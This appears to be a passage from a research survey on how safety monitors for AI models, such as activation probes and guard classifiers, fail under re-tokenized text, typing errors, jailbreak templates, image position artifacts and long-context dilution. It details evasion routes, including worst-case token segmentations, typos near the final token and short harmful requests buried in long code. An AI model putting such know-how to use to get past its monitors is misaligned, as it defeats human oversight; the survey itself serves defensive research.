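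If a linear activation probe has weights w, an item's position adds w·g(position) to its raw score. Suppose the threshold is 2.0 and one corner contributes −0.6. The other features of any content in that corner must then contribute 2.6 before the probe flags it. The probe would repeatedly miss items there that would otherwise score just above the threshold, which fits the blind band in the traffic-light detector. Unlike a true grid-phase effect, this one need not repeat every patch width.

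*What DINO saw*, revised in November 2026, measured how much position information remains in a patch's features by training linear probes to predict the patch's coordinates from them. It used 100 microscope images of even texture. The table shows R², the share of the variation in position that the probes predicted.

| Encoder | R² |
|---|---|
| DINOv3 (small-plus) | 0.97 |
| DINOv2 (small) | 0.86 |
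| DINOv2 (small) after denoising | 0.80 |
| CLIP (base) | 0.12 |
| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels (base) | 0.07 |

The patterns come largely from the model rather than the particular image. In a separate test on DINOv2, a position probe trained on one microscope image scored 0.80 on other parts of that image, 0.59 on a different microscope image and 0.49 on a photograph of an everyday texture. Yang and colleagues' denoiser removed only a little of the information a linear probe can use.

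DINOv3's high score is surprising because it uses rotary positions, which depend only on the distances between patches. But a model can still infer a patch's position from the image's edges, because a patch at the left edge has no neighbours on its left. In a small experiment, *What DINO saw* confirmed that a single attention layer with rotary positions can learn to output coordinates. *INSID3* (2026) found that, as a result, a patch's features in DINOv3 often matched those of the patch at the same location in another image, even though their content differed. The effect was much weaker in DINOv2.

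Low scores for CLIP are encouraging for monitors built on similar encoders, but they don't rule out weak spots, because an encoder can represent some places poorly without making their coordinates easy to read. SigLIP2 also learned from pictures paired with text, and *Grid2Matrix* still found places where its fine detail was hard to recover.

**Removing the position component.** *DINO-KNN* (November 2026) still corrects DINOv3's features before comparing patches. It uses a method from *INSID3* that passes an image of random noise through the encoder and finds the few directions in which the resulting features vary most. Since noise has no meaningful content, these directions mainly reflect position. If they form the columns of a matrix B, the corrected features are F(I − BBᵀ), where F holds the original features and I is the identity matrix. A probe trained on the corrected features cannot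 respond to anything along those directions. The correction does not remove h, the part of the features in which content and position interact.

*What DINO saw* instead retrained the encoders with ALiBi, which weakens attention between patches in proportion to their distance. It measured distances as if the image wrapped around its edges, so that no patch was closer to a border than any other. Linear probes could no longer predict position on the microscope images. The retrained DINOv2 kept most of its ability to mark out objects in photographs, but on enlarged images it was worse at recognizing that patches belonged to the same large object. It also needed about three times as much memory for a 1,500-pixel image.

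*ElasticDino* (Mizrahi, Zaretzky and colleagues, 2026) found the strongest artifacts in areas of photographs where the colour is almost constant. Features that simply followed the picture would hardly change there. The paper measured how well changes in different feature channels agreed with one another and with changes in the image. In these areas, the channels' agreement with one another was 0.29 for DINOv2 and 0.30 for DINOv3, while their agreement with the image was 0.11 and 0.12. At the edges of objects, the gap nearly closed for DINOv2 and reversed for DINOv3, because the features there followed real boundaries.

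The channels thus share many of their artifacts, so the artifacts may not cancel out when a probe combines hundreds of channels. Mizrahi and colleagues also found that objects look thicker in the feature map than in the image, because a patch that contains a little of the object takes on some of its features. Their method moves the features to fit the image's outlines more closely, but it still handles holes smaller than a patch poorly.

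### From coloured grids to real pictures

Coloured grids are useful because every cell has a known answer and the experimenter controls where it falls. But they also have perfectly flat colours and long, evenly spaced straight edges, which few photographs have. A curved or slanted outline passes through the insides of many patches wherever it sits. The two sides of a letter's stroke, three pixels apart, can't both lie on boundaries 16 pixels apart. Most natural content will therefore have some edges inside patches, however it is aligned with the patch grid. Tables, forms and screenshots are closer to the test images, and *Grid2Matrix* presents its test as relevant mainly to such layouts.

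The grid tasks also differ from monitoring in how much detail they require. Copying a grid requires getting hundreds of details right, and counting its cells requires seeing the whole structure, while a monitor may need only a few clear signs to recognize a weapon. A model can therefore fail the grid tests completely and still recognize that weapon at every position. But harmful text in a corner of a picture may depend on a few small marks, with nothing else to make up for a lost one.

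Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested something closer to that case, numbers in small type on a white background. To separate size from sharpness, they enlarged small printed numbers up to 5.5 times without adding detail. Most of the five open models they tested read the larger versions better. One possible reason is that larger text covers more patches and gives the network more tokens to work with. Qwen-VL-Chat, which had been trained on a large amount of printed text, read small numbers about as well as large ones, so training may remove much of this weakness.

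Zhang and colleagues also moved the numbers around the image, separating the effect of their position from the effect of how patch boundaries cut them. Accuracy varied considerably with position. However, the test used models from 2023 and still used plain backgrounds, so it does not show how often a current monitor would miss harmful writing in a photograph.

The newer experiments also used models that are no longer the latest. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Claude 3.7, Claude 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.2 and the Gemini 3 models date from 2025. Developers have since released newer generations, which may have learned to handle these grids. Some designs have changed more fundamentally. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a version of Gemma 4 with no separate image encoder, in which a single linear step turns the picture into 280 tokens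 for the language model. Edges can still fall between its tokens, but weak spots and position patterns found in other models' encoders may not carry over to it.

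## Language models when the same text is divided differently

If a model's answer changes when the characters stay the same and only the tokens differ, the segmentation must be the cause. Researchers can test this by feeding chosen tokens directly to an open model. The effect ranges from almost nothing to nearly complete failure, depending on the model, the task, and whether the segmentation is random or chosen to cause errors.

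### Large chat models under random segmentation

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models (models trained further to answer requests) on 20 benchmarks covering subjects such as general knowledge, common sense and mathematics. They re-cut the questions in two ways. Random segmentation split the canonical tokens into smaller ones, choosing uniformly among all the finer segmentations. Character-level segmentation made each character its own token. The table shows the percentage of its canonical score that each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

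| Model | Random segmentation | Character-level segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1 | 62.0 |

Scores fell further the more tokens a segmentation had relative to the canonical one. The models that scored best on canonical text also retained the most performance, which suggests that stronger models are more robust, but three models are too few to establish this. All three date from 2024, so current models may do better.

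The percentages understate some losses, because a model can get some questions right by guessing. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, random segmentation lowered Llama's accuracy from 86.2% to 67.0%. Llama kept 78% of its score but lost more than half of its advantage over the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen lost only five points. Of the 20 benchmarks, BoolQ is perhaps the closest to a safety monitor's task, which is also to read a text and give one of two verdicts.

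A model sometimes does better with a segmentation other than the canonical one. Character-level segmentation raised Llama's accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%, and at choosing the right description of a piece of code from 68.6% to 82.9%. Grouping digits in threes from the right instead of the left raised Llama's accuracy on ten-digit sums from 36.5% to 70.2%. A monitor could therefore also miss something in the canonical segmentation that it would catch in another.

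### Why instruction tuning helps

But base models, which have learned only to continue text, wrote near-gibberish when Zheng and colleagues gave them requests split into characters. At most 32% of the words they wrote were among the 10,000 most common in English. Most of the improvement came in the first stage of instruction tuning, when developers train a model on example requests and responses.

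To find out which part of that stage matters, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama base model in several ways. After ordinary instruction tuning, 79% of its words were common English words. The figure was 7% when they removed the markers that separate the request from the response, and 18% when they kept the markers but replaced each request with the opening of a response. To avoid copying the style of the request, the model apparently has to learn that the request and its answer are separate turns.

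Two further tests suggest that base models go wrong because they treat unusually split words as misspelled and then imitate the supposed mistakes. The Llama-3.1 base model correctly repeated words that had been split into characters 91% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 92% of the time, so both recognize the words. But when they had to choose which of two words was misspelled, one a real misspelling and the other a correct word in unusual tokens, they scored 48% and 56%, close to chance. The instruction-tuned version also seems to treat the correct words as misspelled, but it answers normally.

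This is partly reassuring for monitors, because a guard classifier produces a verdict instead of a long continuation and so has little opportunity to imitate strange spelling. However, if the model processes re-cut text like misspelled text, a probe that is less accurate on text with typos may also be less accurate on text split into unusual tokens.

### A small model on letter puzzles

Steger and colleagues obtained much worse results with Llama-3.2-1B, a model with one billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on canonical text to answer simple questions about words, such as which of four words ends in a certain letter or which is the shortest. Its accuracy fell from 94.0% with canonical tokens to 64.2% with segmentations drawn uniformly from all possible segmentations of the question.

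They then searched for the segmentation of each question that most favoured a wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 6.1%, far below chance. This is a worst-case test, so the model gets a question wrong if the search finds even one segmentation, among a vast number, that makes it fail. A more thorough search might lower the figure further.

### Training on many segmentations

Steger and colleagues' remedy is to fine-tune the model on text cut in many different ways, a method known as stochastic tokenization. The vocabulary stays the same, and the finished model needs no more compute to run. They compared several ways of choosing how to cut the text.

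StochasTok, an existing method, picks a token at random, replaces it with two shorter tokens that spell the same characters, and repeats. It can't reach every segmentation. For example, if the vocabulary contains *revolution*, *re*, *vol* and *ution*, but neither *revol* nor *volution*, StochasTok can't split *revolution* into *re · vol · ution*, because the first split would have to produce one of the missing tokens. The segmentations it can reach are also not equally likely.

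**StochasTok-Uni** uses StochasTok's method to decide how many times to split each token, but then chooses uniformly among all the token's segmentations with the required number of pieces, so it can split *revolution* into three pieces directly.

**Uniform-K** fixes the number of extra tokens for the whole text and chooses uniformly among all segmentations with that number. Its tokens can also cross canonical boundaries, for instance by joining the end of one canonical token to the start of the next.

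When training added only one split for every ten tokens, the loss under random segmentation fell from 29.8 points to 11.7 with StochasTok, 8.8 with StochasTok-Uni and 4.8 with Uniform-K. With one split for every two tokens, all three methods kept the loss below one point. The test used uniformly drawn segmentations, which favors methods that train on similar ones.

The worst case is harder to fix. Accuracy under the worst segmentation found was 69.6% after training with Uniform-K, compared with 6.1% after canonical training. For about a quarter of the questions that the model normally answers correctly, there is still a segmentation that makes it fail. A developer who tested only random segmentations would not notice this, because the average loss of accuracy had almost vanished.

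Uniform sampling both covers more segmentations and gives them equal weight. To separate these effects, Steger and colleagues extended StochasTok to allow splits into three, which widened its coverage but kept its unequal weighting. They also restricted StochasTok-Uni to the segmentations that StochasTok can reach, which kept the equal weighting without the wider coverage. In the more demanding worst-case tests, wider coverage improved robustness, while equal weighting alone made no significant difference. This makes sense because a worst-case test can exploit any kind of segmentation that training left out. Equal weighting is still useful in practice, because a method that almost never produces certain segmentations effectively leaves them out of training.

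BPE-dropout, an older method, randomly skips some of the tokenizer's merges. Developers can set how often it skips a merge, but not how much the segmentation changes. With half the merges skipped, one sentence gained anywhere from 6 to 44 tokens, and some segmentations came up far more often than others. Training with BPE-dropout still made the model more robust than training on the canonical segmentation did.

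Training on varied segmentations also makes a model's activations more stable. For each of 1,000 common words, Steger and colleagues compared the model's activations for the canonical tokens with those for 50 other segmentations. Fine-tuning on varied segmentations brought the activations closer together, especially in the deeper layers, while fine-tuning on canonical text did not. An activation probe might therefore also benefit if the model it reads were trained this way.

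The remedy hurts performance more in pre-training, when a model first learns language. A model with 50 million parameters, pre-trained on varied segmentations, was worse at predicting ordinary text and scored 33.0% instead of 37.8% on simple science questions. This was partly because it had to learn to write unusual tokens as well as read them. Fine-tuning avoids this by varying only the segmentation of the question and keeping that of the answer canonical.

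### Which result applies to a guard classifier?

The two studies report their results in different units, which exaggerates the contrast. Steger and colleagues' model fell from 94.0% to 64.2%, so it kept 68% of its score, a little less than the 73% that OLMo-2 kept. Qwen still kept far more, at 93%, but the studies also differ in model size, fine-tuning and tasks.

Steger and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning, giving it ten worked examples in the prompt instead. This helps to separate the explanations:

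| Model and task | Canonical | Random segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, fine-tuned, letter puzzles | 94.0 | 64.2 |
| 8B, examples only, letter puzzles | 83.9 | 70.3 |
| 8B, examples only, science questions | 78.1 | 71.3 |
| 8B, examples only, cause and effect | 92.0 | 84.6 |
| 8B, examples only, everyday physical tasks | 81.4 | 79.5 |

On the same letter puzzles, the larger model without fine-tuning lost less than half as much as the small one. On tasks that depend on meaning, including three not shown here, it lost only two to seven points. The models in the first two rows differ in both size and fine-tuning, so the table can't show which mattered more. Fine-tuning on canonical text alone could make a model rely more on the usual tokens.

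None of these factors protects a model from the worst segmentations on letter puzzles. With five canonically segmented examples in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 18.8% under the worst segmentation found. Segmenting the examples differently raised accuracy to about 50%. Zheng and colleagues tested only random and character-level segmentations, so their results don't show how well chat models withstand segmentations chosen to cause errors.

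A small guard classifier has something in common with both studies. Developers typically fine-tune it on canonical text, as Steger and colleagues did with their small model. Some guards are not chat models. *Opir* (2026), for example, describes a family of guards that use an encoder, a network that reads the whole text at once and scores it against a list of labels. Such guards lack the instruction tuning that Zheng and colleagues credit with making chat models robust. But recognizing threats or hate speech, as a guard must, depends more on meaning than on individual letters.

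Neither study tested a guard, but it is reasonable to infer from their results that random re-cutting would hurt a small guard more than a strong chat model but less than the letter-puzzle model, and that a deliberately chosen segmentation could do much more damage. This applies only when someone passes tokens to the guard directly, since a guard that receives text re-encodes it.

An activation probe doesn't have that protection. It often reads activations from a large chat model that handles unusual token splits well, but the probe may have been trained only on activations from text tokenized in the default way. The chat model could therefore process an unusually split request correctly while the probe misclassifies it.

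### Other languages and scripts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested three instruction-tuned models on six tasks in 27 languages. The table shows each model's average drop in score under non-canonical tokenization, as a percentage of its score under canonical tokenization.

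| Model | Random segmentation | Character-level segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9 | 20.9 |

Llama's performance dropped about twice as much as it did in Zheng and colleagues' mostly English tests. The tasks and sampling methods also differ, so language may not explain the whole gap. Larger versions of Qwen3 were somewhat more robust. On questions about a passage, random segmentation lowered performance by 14.6% in the version with 4 billion parameters and by 10.8% in the version with 14 billion.

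The effect of re-cutting a text depends partly on how finely the canonical tokenizer already cuts it. Tokenizers often split non-English words into several tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi found that even within English, questions with more tokens per word were less likely to still be answered correctly after re-cutting. In their statistical model, one extra token per word reduced the odds of a correct answer by about two-thirds. The association was much weaker in Basque and Italian.

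Re-cut text usually has more tokens, so its length might cause the failures. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated a test of science questions using segmentations at most 5% longer than the canonical ones:

| Language | Canonical | Re-cut, similar length |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.0 | 87.9 |
| Chinese | 86.9 | 86.7 |
| Arabic | 78.3 | 73.0 |
| Hungarian | 78.9 | 71.1 |
| Nepali | 57.6 | 50.8 |

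The paper concludes that the loss largely persists and that moving the boundaries matters in itself. The second conclusion holds for several languages, but the first is too strong. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.8 points across the 24 languages in this test, whereas Qwen3-8B, which appears to be the model used here, lost 6.5 points on the same kind of question without the limit on length. Length may account for some of the difference, but so may the boundaries, because a segmentation with few extra tokens tends to keep more of the original ones.

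The number of possible segmentations varies widely between languages and tokenizers. Qwen3's tokenizer cuts Gujarati almost into single characters, so a typical sentence has only about 13 segmentations. Gemma 3's tokenizer allows about 10⁶⁰ for the same sentence. A tester could check every segmentation of a Gujarati sentence for Qwen3 but only a tiny sample for Gemma 3. A model can lose accuracy even when a sentence has few segmentations. Qwen3's tokenizer allows only a few thousand for a typical Bengali sentence, but random re-cutting lowered the model's accuracy on Bengali science questions from 57.7% to 52.6%.

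Another experiment by Ghosh and Jyothi is closer to what an activation probe does. They took the final activation of the last token in a sentence and searched for the sentence in another language whose activation was most similar. This found the correct translation most often with canonical tokens. Re-cutting the text reduced accuracy most for Thai, while Chinese, Japanese and Korean were relatively stable. European languages with plenty of training data had the highest accuracy on canonical tokens but also some of the largest drops, so good performance on canonical text doesn't guarantee stable activations.

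Training on varied segmentations helped less in Ghosh and Jyothi's experiments than in Steger and colleagues'. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned a model on 1,116 English science questions, each cut in 30 ways that ranged from canonical to character-level. Its accuracy across all languages rose from 78.3% to 81.8% on canonical text and from 71.8% to 74.8% on randomly cut text, but the relative loss from random cutting barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.6%. Fine-tuning on 30 identical canonical copies of each question increased that loss to 9.4%, so varied training mainly prevented fine-tuning from making the model more dependent on its usual tokens.

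These results may differ from Steger and colleagues' because the models changed by different amounts. Steger and colleagues used a learning rate 40 times as high, which made each training update larger. They also tested their model on the kinds of puzzle it was trained on. A developer who trains a guard on varied English text can't assume that the benefit will extend to other languages.

### Changing the tokenizer

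Developers can also choose a tokenizer that makes the model less sensitive. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 tokenizers by training a separate model with each one, keeping the architecture, the sources of training text and the starting weights the same. It then tested the models on about 5,000 questions with realistic changes such as typos, missing accents and decorative letters. These changes edit the text itself, so the results don't cover cases where the same text is divided differently.

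On average, the models lost 24% of their accuracy when the text was changed. The loss was smallest with the TokenMonster tokenizer (17%) and largest with Tekken (27%). Some of this loss comes from the way the test was made. Altıntaş and colleagues chose questions that most of the models could answer in their original form, so almost any rewording would lower the scores. This affects all the models, so the comparison between tokenizers is more informative than the size of the loss.

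TokenMonster had a small vocabulary built only from English text, yet it did best across five languages. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest this is because it represents a word much the same way wherever it appears. Many tokenizers use different tokens for *hello* with and without a space in front. Model size made little difference. With the Llama tokenizer, the loss was 26% at both 300 million and one billion parameters, and 22% at seven billion.

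One of the 14 models reads bytes, the basic units in which computers store text, using the tokenizer from an earlier model called ByT5. If each byte is one token, every string has exactly one segmentation, so nobody can divide it differently. The byte-level model lost only 4% of its accuracy on English spelling and grammar errors, compared with an average of 11%. Its overall loss was 22%, only slightly better than average, and it lost 53% when letters appeared in decorative Unicode forms, because those have entirely different bytes. XGLM lost only 11% on these forms because its software converts decorative letters to plain ones before tokenizing, which a guard classifier could also do.

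Training on text divided in varied ways doesn't reliably help models with edited text either. When Steger and colleagues tested their 50-million-parameter model on TokSuite, this training raised its accuracy on questions with neighbouring-key typos from 29% to 41%, but lowered it on questions with contractions from 59% to 41%. Each set has only about 40 questions, so both changes could be partly due to chance. Overall accuracy on canonical tokens fell slightly, from 37.5% to 36.2%.

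Byte-level models have improved since ByT5. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 200 million to 3 billion parameters. On a test of spelling and word manipulation, the byte-level models scored above 99% at every size, while comparable models with ordinary tokens scored between 70% and 81%. An ordinary token holds about four bytes, so a byte-level model has the drawback of needing more computation to process about four times as many positions. Byte-level models outperformed ordinary models with the same number of parameters, but did worse than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation.

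Models that read bytes still do some segmentation internally. *Byte Language Models* also found that, in the middle layers, attention concentrated on positions near the ends of words, where the model had gathered information about the preceding letters. Other designs group bytes explicitly, which *Bolmo* (2025) describes as a tokenization step inside the model. Editing the text can change these groups, but a user can't supply different groups for the same text the way they can supply different tokens to an ordinary model.

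These recent studies concentrate on general language tasks, but *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier byte-level safety classifier, which Google's Jigsaw unit built to detect toxic comments in many languages. It did better than strong baselines in tests that included hateful emoji and words disguised so that people could still read them, and Jigsaw put it into production. A byte-level monitor is therefore practical, but these tests don't show how much of its advantage came from reading bytes. Measuring that would require a comparison like TokSuite's, with guard classifiers that differ only in their tokenizers.

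## Tests of safety monitors themselves

Most published tests of how small input changes affect safety monitors involve activation probes on text. In the most detailed study, David and colleagues measured how far a typing error moves a model's activations and how many malicious prompts a probe misses as a result.

### What a typing error does to activations

David and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B on 100 ordinary prompts. They mistyped a single letter and compared the activations before and after. At the affected token, the activation vector turned by an average of 43 to 56 degrees, depending on the model and the layer, while its length barely changed.

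When a vector of length R turns by an angle θ, its tip moves a distance of 2R·sin(θ/2), which is 0.85R at 50 degrees. The resulting change in a linear probe's score also depends on how closely the movement aligns with the probe's weights.

For comparison, the final activations that Llama computes for two different prompts are 34.6 degrees apart on average. This comparison exaggerates the effect of a typing error, because the final token is the same end-of-message marker in every prompt, whereas a typing error replaces one token with another, whose activation would differ anyway.

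Less than 15% of the effect remains about ten tokens after the error, probably because later tokens also draw on the rest of the message, which has not changed. In Llama, an error ten tokens before the end turned the final activation by only 4.7 degrees, compared with 26.4 degrees for the most disruptive single error tested, which was right next to the end. A probe that reads only the final token is therefore exposed mainly to errors in the last few words.

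### Reading one token or many

The probe tests used only Llama. David and colleagues trained probes on 168,440 messages from 29 public datasets. About a third were malicious, including scams, harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (text that tries to make a model follow someone else's instructions). The training text was unaltered, while the test messages had an average of 3.3 changed characters, mostly near the end.

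For the linear probe that reads only the final token, errors cut detection from 97.4% to 85.4% at a 1% false-alarm rate, so the probe missed 146 malicious messages per 1,000 instead of 26. At a 5% false-alarm rate, detection fell by only 2.8 percentage points. The probability that a malicious message scores above a harmless one fell from 0.998 to 0.993, so a developer who tracked only that figure would have seen almost no change.

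Most malicious messages kept nearly the same score, but one in twenty lost 0.49 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. One in twenty harmless messages gained at least 0.185. These gains explain part of the measured drop in detection, because David and colleagues reset the threshold so that 1% of the harmless messages with errors were flagged, and higher scores among harmless messages raise that threshold. A service that kept its old threshold would have fewer additional misses but more false alarms.

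A small neural network reading the same token did no better than the linear probe, losing 12.5 percentage points of detection at a 1% false alarm rate. Probes that read more tokens lost much less. The table shows the loss for each probe.

| Probe | Errors near the end | Errors throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, final token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, average of all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
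| Attention over all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Highest-scoring tokens (MultiMax) | 0.5 | 3.9 |

The attention probe computes a weighted average whose weights depend on the activations. MultiMax adds up the highest score that each of its several learned detectors gives to any token.

The last column shows a stress test with errors in about half of the words. The final-token probe lost less here than it did with a few errors near the end, as expected if distance from the reading point matters more than the number of errors. The neural network that averages over all tokens had been the steadiest probe but became the worst. David and colleagues explain that a plain average counts every disturbed token, while attention and MultiMax can rely on the tokens that still carry the signal. This is plausible, but the average of the last 16 tokens also counts them all equally and lost only 4.5 points. The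 neural network's processing of each token before averaging may be part of the problem. A linear probe that averages over the whole message would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the comparison didn't include one.

A missed message is dangerous only if the model can still act on it. To check this, David and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare 594 pairs of replies, one to the clean message and one to the version with errors. Claude judged that the model had understood the same request in 94.6% of pairs, so spelling that could mislead a probe usually didn't prevent the model from understanding the message. The replies were equivalent in content and in whether the model refused in only 76.6% of pairs, and most of the differences occurred under heavy misspelling.

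### Training on errors or reading further on

One remedy is to train the probe on text with typing errors. David and colleagues added random combinations of errors to the training messages, which raised the final-token probe's detection on the test messages with errors from 85.4% to 93.8%. Detection on clean text did not get worse. However, the developer has to anticipate the kinds of errors that users will make.

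The more effective remedy works because the disturbance fades quickly. Software appends a fixed, neutral passage of about 30 tokens to the user's message, and the probe reads the activation at the end of that passage. The software then discards the passage, so it doesn't affect the model's reply. A linear probe trained to read at this point detected 99.3% of malicious messages in clean text and 98.7% in text with errors.

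The passage adds less than 4 milliseconds when the model processes one message at a time, and 71 to 135 milliseconds when it processes 32 together. Putting the passage in a separate system message, instead of adding it to the user's message, roughly halved the remaining shift in the activation.

These detection rates are for errors near the end, where moving the reading point should help most, and for messages that resemble the training data. David and colleagues repeated the test on seven datasets that contained both malicious and harmless messages, leaving each one out of training in turn. The table shows the average detection rates at a 1% false alarm rate.

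| Linear probe reads | Clean text | Text with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Final token of the message | 38.9 | 35.4 |
| End of the fixed passage | 47.2 | 42.7 |

On unfamiliar data, the fixed passage still improves detection, but it no longer reduces the loss from typing errors. Unfamiliar data lowers detection far more than typing errors do. Even on clean text, the final-token probe detected less than half as many malicious messages as it did on familiar data, and its detection rate on individual datasets ranged from 0.5% to 93.5%. On the two datasets where it detected more than 80% of malicious messages, errors lowered its rate by 8 and 11 percentage points. The average loss looks small because the probe detected so few malicious messages on the hardest datasets that errors could barely lower its rate there.

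False alarms can be just as extreme. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, all five types of probe flagged at least 97% of the messages in one unfamiliar collection of harmless conversations in which a model used software tools. A developer with limited time would probably gain more from broadening the probes' training data than from protecting them against typing errors.

### Do the token boundaries matter?

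These experiments were not designed to isolate the effect of segmentation. To measure the rotation of 43 to 56 degrees, David and colleagues used only errors that left the number of tokens in the word unchanged. The measurement therefore shows what happens when one token replaces another, and not what happens when the tokenizer divides a word into more pieces. (A word of two tokens could still split at a different letter without changing the count.)

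The probe tests had no such restriction. Some of the misspellings may have changed how the tokenizer split the words, and David and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate this effect from the others. The 12-point loss is good evidence that harmless-looking edits can make a probe miss malicious text, but it is not evidence that token boundaries cause the misses.

In one of their measurements, a type of error that can change the token boundaries turned Llama's final activation by 3.4 degrees when it occurred ten tokens before the end, compared with 4.7 degrees for a mistyped letter. This gives no sign that moving the boundaries is especially disruptive, but it is a single comparison, at a distance where most of the effect has already faded. Feeding a probe the same characters in different tokens, as researchers have done with chat models, would test this directly.

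### What the final token leaves out

A final-token probe can also fail when the text near the end is spelled correctly. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, studied such probes on three models. Doda trained the probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on new harmful requests, first alone and then inside published jailbreak templates, which surround a request with other text such as role play. False alarms come from harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

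| Share of prompts flagged (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Wrapped harmful requests | 72.2 | 86.9 | 63.6 |
| Harmless prompts (false alarms) | 23.0 | 32.5 | 36.0 |

Lowering the threshold would catch more of the wrapped requests, but the false alarm rates are already far too high for most services. Making the probe larger didn't reliably improve detection. Each probe first reduces the activation to 64 numbers. Raising this to 1,024 increased detection of wrapped requests by 5.8 points for Llama and 0.7 points for Mistral, but reduced it by 7.9 points for OLMo3.

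Doda also measured how much of the relevant signal the probes can register. Let d be the average difference between the final activations of missed jailbreaks and those of ordinary harmless prompts. The 64 numbers respond only to the part of d that lies in a 64-dimensional subspace. If Π is the projection onto that subspace, the visible share is

‖Πd‖² / ‖d‖².

The probes are sensitive to between 2.4% and 3.5% of the difference that distinguishes the missed jailbreaks, compared with between 9.0% and 12.6% of the difference between plain harmful prompts and harmless ones. For a random direction, the figure would be about 1.6% (64/4,096), because these models' activations have 4,096 dimensions. The probes are therefore only slightly more sensitive to what distinguishes the missed jailbreaks than to an arbitrary change.

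Doda next ran the same probes on every token of the missed prompts. Software could locate the original harmful request in 279 of them, and in every case the probe gave a high score there and a low one at the end. This is weak evidence that the probe detected the request and then lost it, because when Doda took the highest score anywhere in a prompt, the probes also flagged all the harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The probes were trained only on final tokens, so a high score in the middle of a prompt is not a reliable sign that the text is harmful.

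Better evidence comes from a separate detector that reads the whole sequence of activations. Doda built one statistical model of the sequences that plain harmful prompts produce and another for harmless prompts, then compared how well each fits a new prompt:

s = (1/T) · [log p_harm(z) − log p_benign(z)].

Here z is the sequence of activations, reduced to 64 dimensions per token, and T is its length. This detector caught 97% to 98% of the wrapped requests, with false alarm rates of 6% to 15%. It had seen no jailbreaks in training, so the final-token probes miss usable evidence in the activations. However, the main comparison includes no harmless requests in the same templates, so the detector may partly be reacting to the templates rather than to harm. Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool, not a finished monitor.

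These misses show how much a probe's verdict can depend on where the probe reads. They are not blind spots caused by how the model cuts up its input, because wrapping a request changes the words around it.

### How averaging hides a short request

Pooling over all tokens protects a probe from a few typing errors, but it creates another weakness. A linear probe that averages over n tokens computes

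f = (1/n) · Σⱼ w·xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the activation at token j. If a harmful request of 100 tokens sits among 900,000 tokens of ordinary computer code, it supplies only 1/9,000 of the average. When Kramár and colleagues tested probes for Gemini on requests for help with cyberattacks, the averaging probe missed almost every request surrounded by this much code.

The table shows the percentage of attacks missed in short and long prompts, and the percentage of harmless long prompts flagged.

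| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| MultiMax | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 |

Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe but made training 22 times as expensive. MultiMax found nearly all the long attacks without such training, because adding harmless text doesn't lower a maximum. But every extra token is another chance for a high score, which probably explains why MultiMax also flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.3% of harmless short ones.

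For their further experiments, Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise, a probe that computes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest result. A single odd token then has less influence, and a short harmful passage still stands out. David and colleagues did not test this design. The effect of a typing error lasts for about ten tokens, so one error could disturb a whole stretch, though a longer harmful passage would usually include other stretches that the error does not affect.

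Other unfamiliar inputs remained difficult for the chosen probe, which missed 26% of attacks that developed gradually over a conversation. It also missed 42% of harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as parts of a story, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of the same requests. No monitor was best on every type of input, and Kramár and colleagues warn that many of their results have large error bars. The main experiments show that probes depend on context and length, but they did not test the effect of dividing the same text into tokens differently.

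They also tested a combined system in which the probe decides clear cases and sends uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the probe sent on about 8% of prompts, the estimated error was lower than for either monitor alone. This works only if the probe's mistakes fall in the uncertain range. The large drops in score that David and colleagues measured suggest that a typing error could sometimes change a malicious message's score from clearly harmful to clearly harmless, so that the probe would not send it to Gemini.

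### Simulated changes to activations

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, reported a much more extreme failure. They scaled the final activation vectors of two Qwen models to length 1 and trained a linear classifier to detect toxic comments from them. They then added artificial disturbances to the vectors to imitate a model update, without retraining the classifier.

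On undisturbed vectors, the classifier scored a toxic comment above a harmless one 85% to 90% of the time. A disturbance of size 0.028 reduced this to 50%, the level of chance, while disturbances below 0.01 did little harm. The classifier's confidence stayed high, exceeding 80% in 72% of its mistakes, so a developer who monitored only average confidence would get little warning.

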